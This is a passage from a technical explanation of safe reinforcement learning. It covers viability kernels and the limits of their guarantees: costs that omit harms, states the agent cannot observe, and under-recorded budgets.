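The result holds for every state, without a confidence level or a sampling distribution, and for any policy that proposes the actions, as long as the controls satisfy the condition. The method requires the equations of motion. These can be a neural network, but the proof then applies to the learned model. If the real system behaves differently, a verified set can still contain states from which a constraint violation is unavoidable.

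### Harms missing from the cost function

All these guarantees concern the cost function as the designer wrote it. Wang and Zhang, for example, assume that the cost depends only on the next state, and every state with a cost of zero counts as safe. Better data or a larger network brings the learned set closer to the kernel for that cost, but even the exact kernel doesn't account for a harm that the cost omits.

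Brahmanage and Kumar's ship incurs a cost only for coming too close to another vessel, so a ship heading for an empty stretch of shore at full speed is viable under this cost. Their results include a milder case, in which the method that spent the least time at close quarters also drove its ships far faster than the captains did. Robust planning does not fix this problem, because it varies the transition probabilities and leaves the cost unchanged. The designer has to add the missing harm to the cost and compute or learn the kernel again.

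### States the agent cannot observe

The one-step check also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Sometimes extra caution makes up for missing information. For example, if a car at speed 4 needs 12 free cells to stop on ice instead of the usual 6, a driver who doesn't know whether the road is icy can always leave 12.

Even a cautious agent cannot always guarantee safety from a state in the kernel if it cannot tell which state it is in. Suppose a car in fog is too close to a fork to stop, and one of the two branches is blocked. Whichever branch is blocked, turning onto the other is viable, so both states are in the kernel. But a driver who cannot tell which branch is blocked has no action that is viable in both states.

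The correct check uses the set of all states compatible with what the agent has observed. An action passes only if it keeps the agent safe in every state in the set, including after the observations that follow. This restores the one-step condition, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of possible hidden conditions, so ten conditions give 1,023 sets for every visible state.

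The remaining budget can also be hidden. If a meter records only 90% of each cost, an agent can keep the recorded total within B while the true total exceeds B by about 11%.
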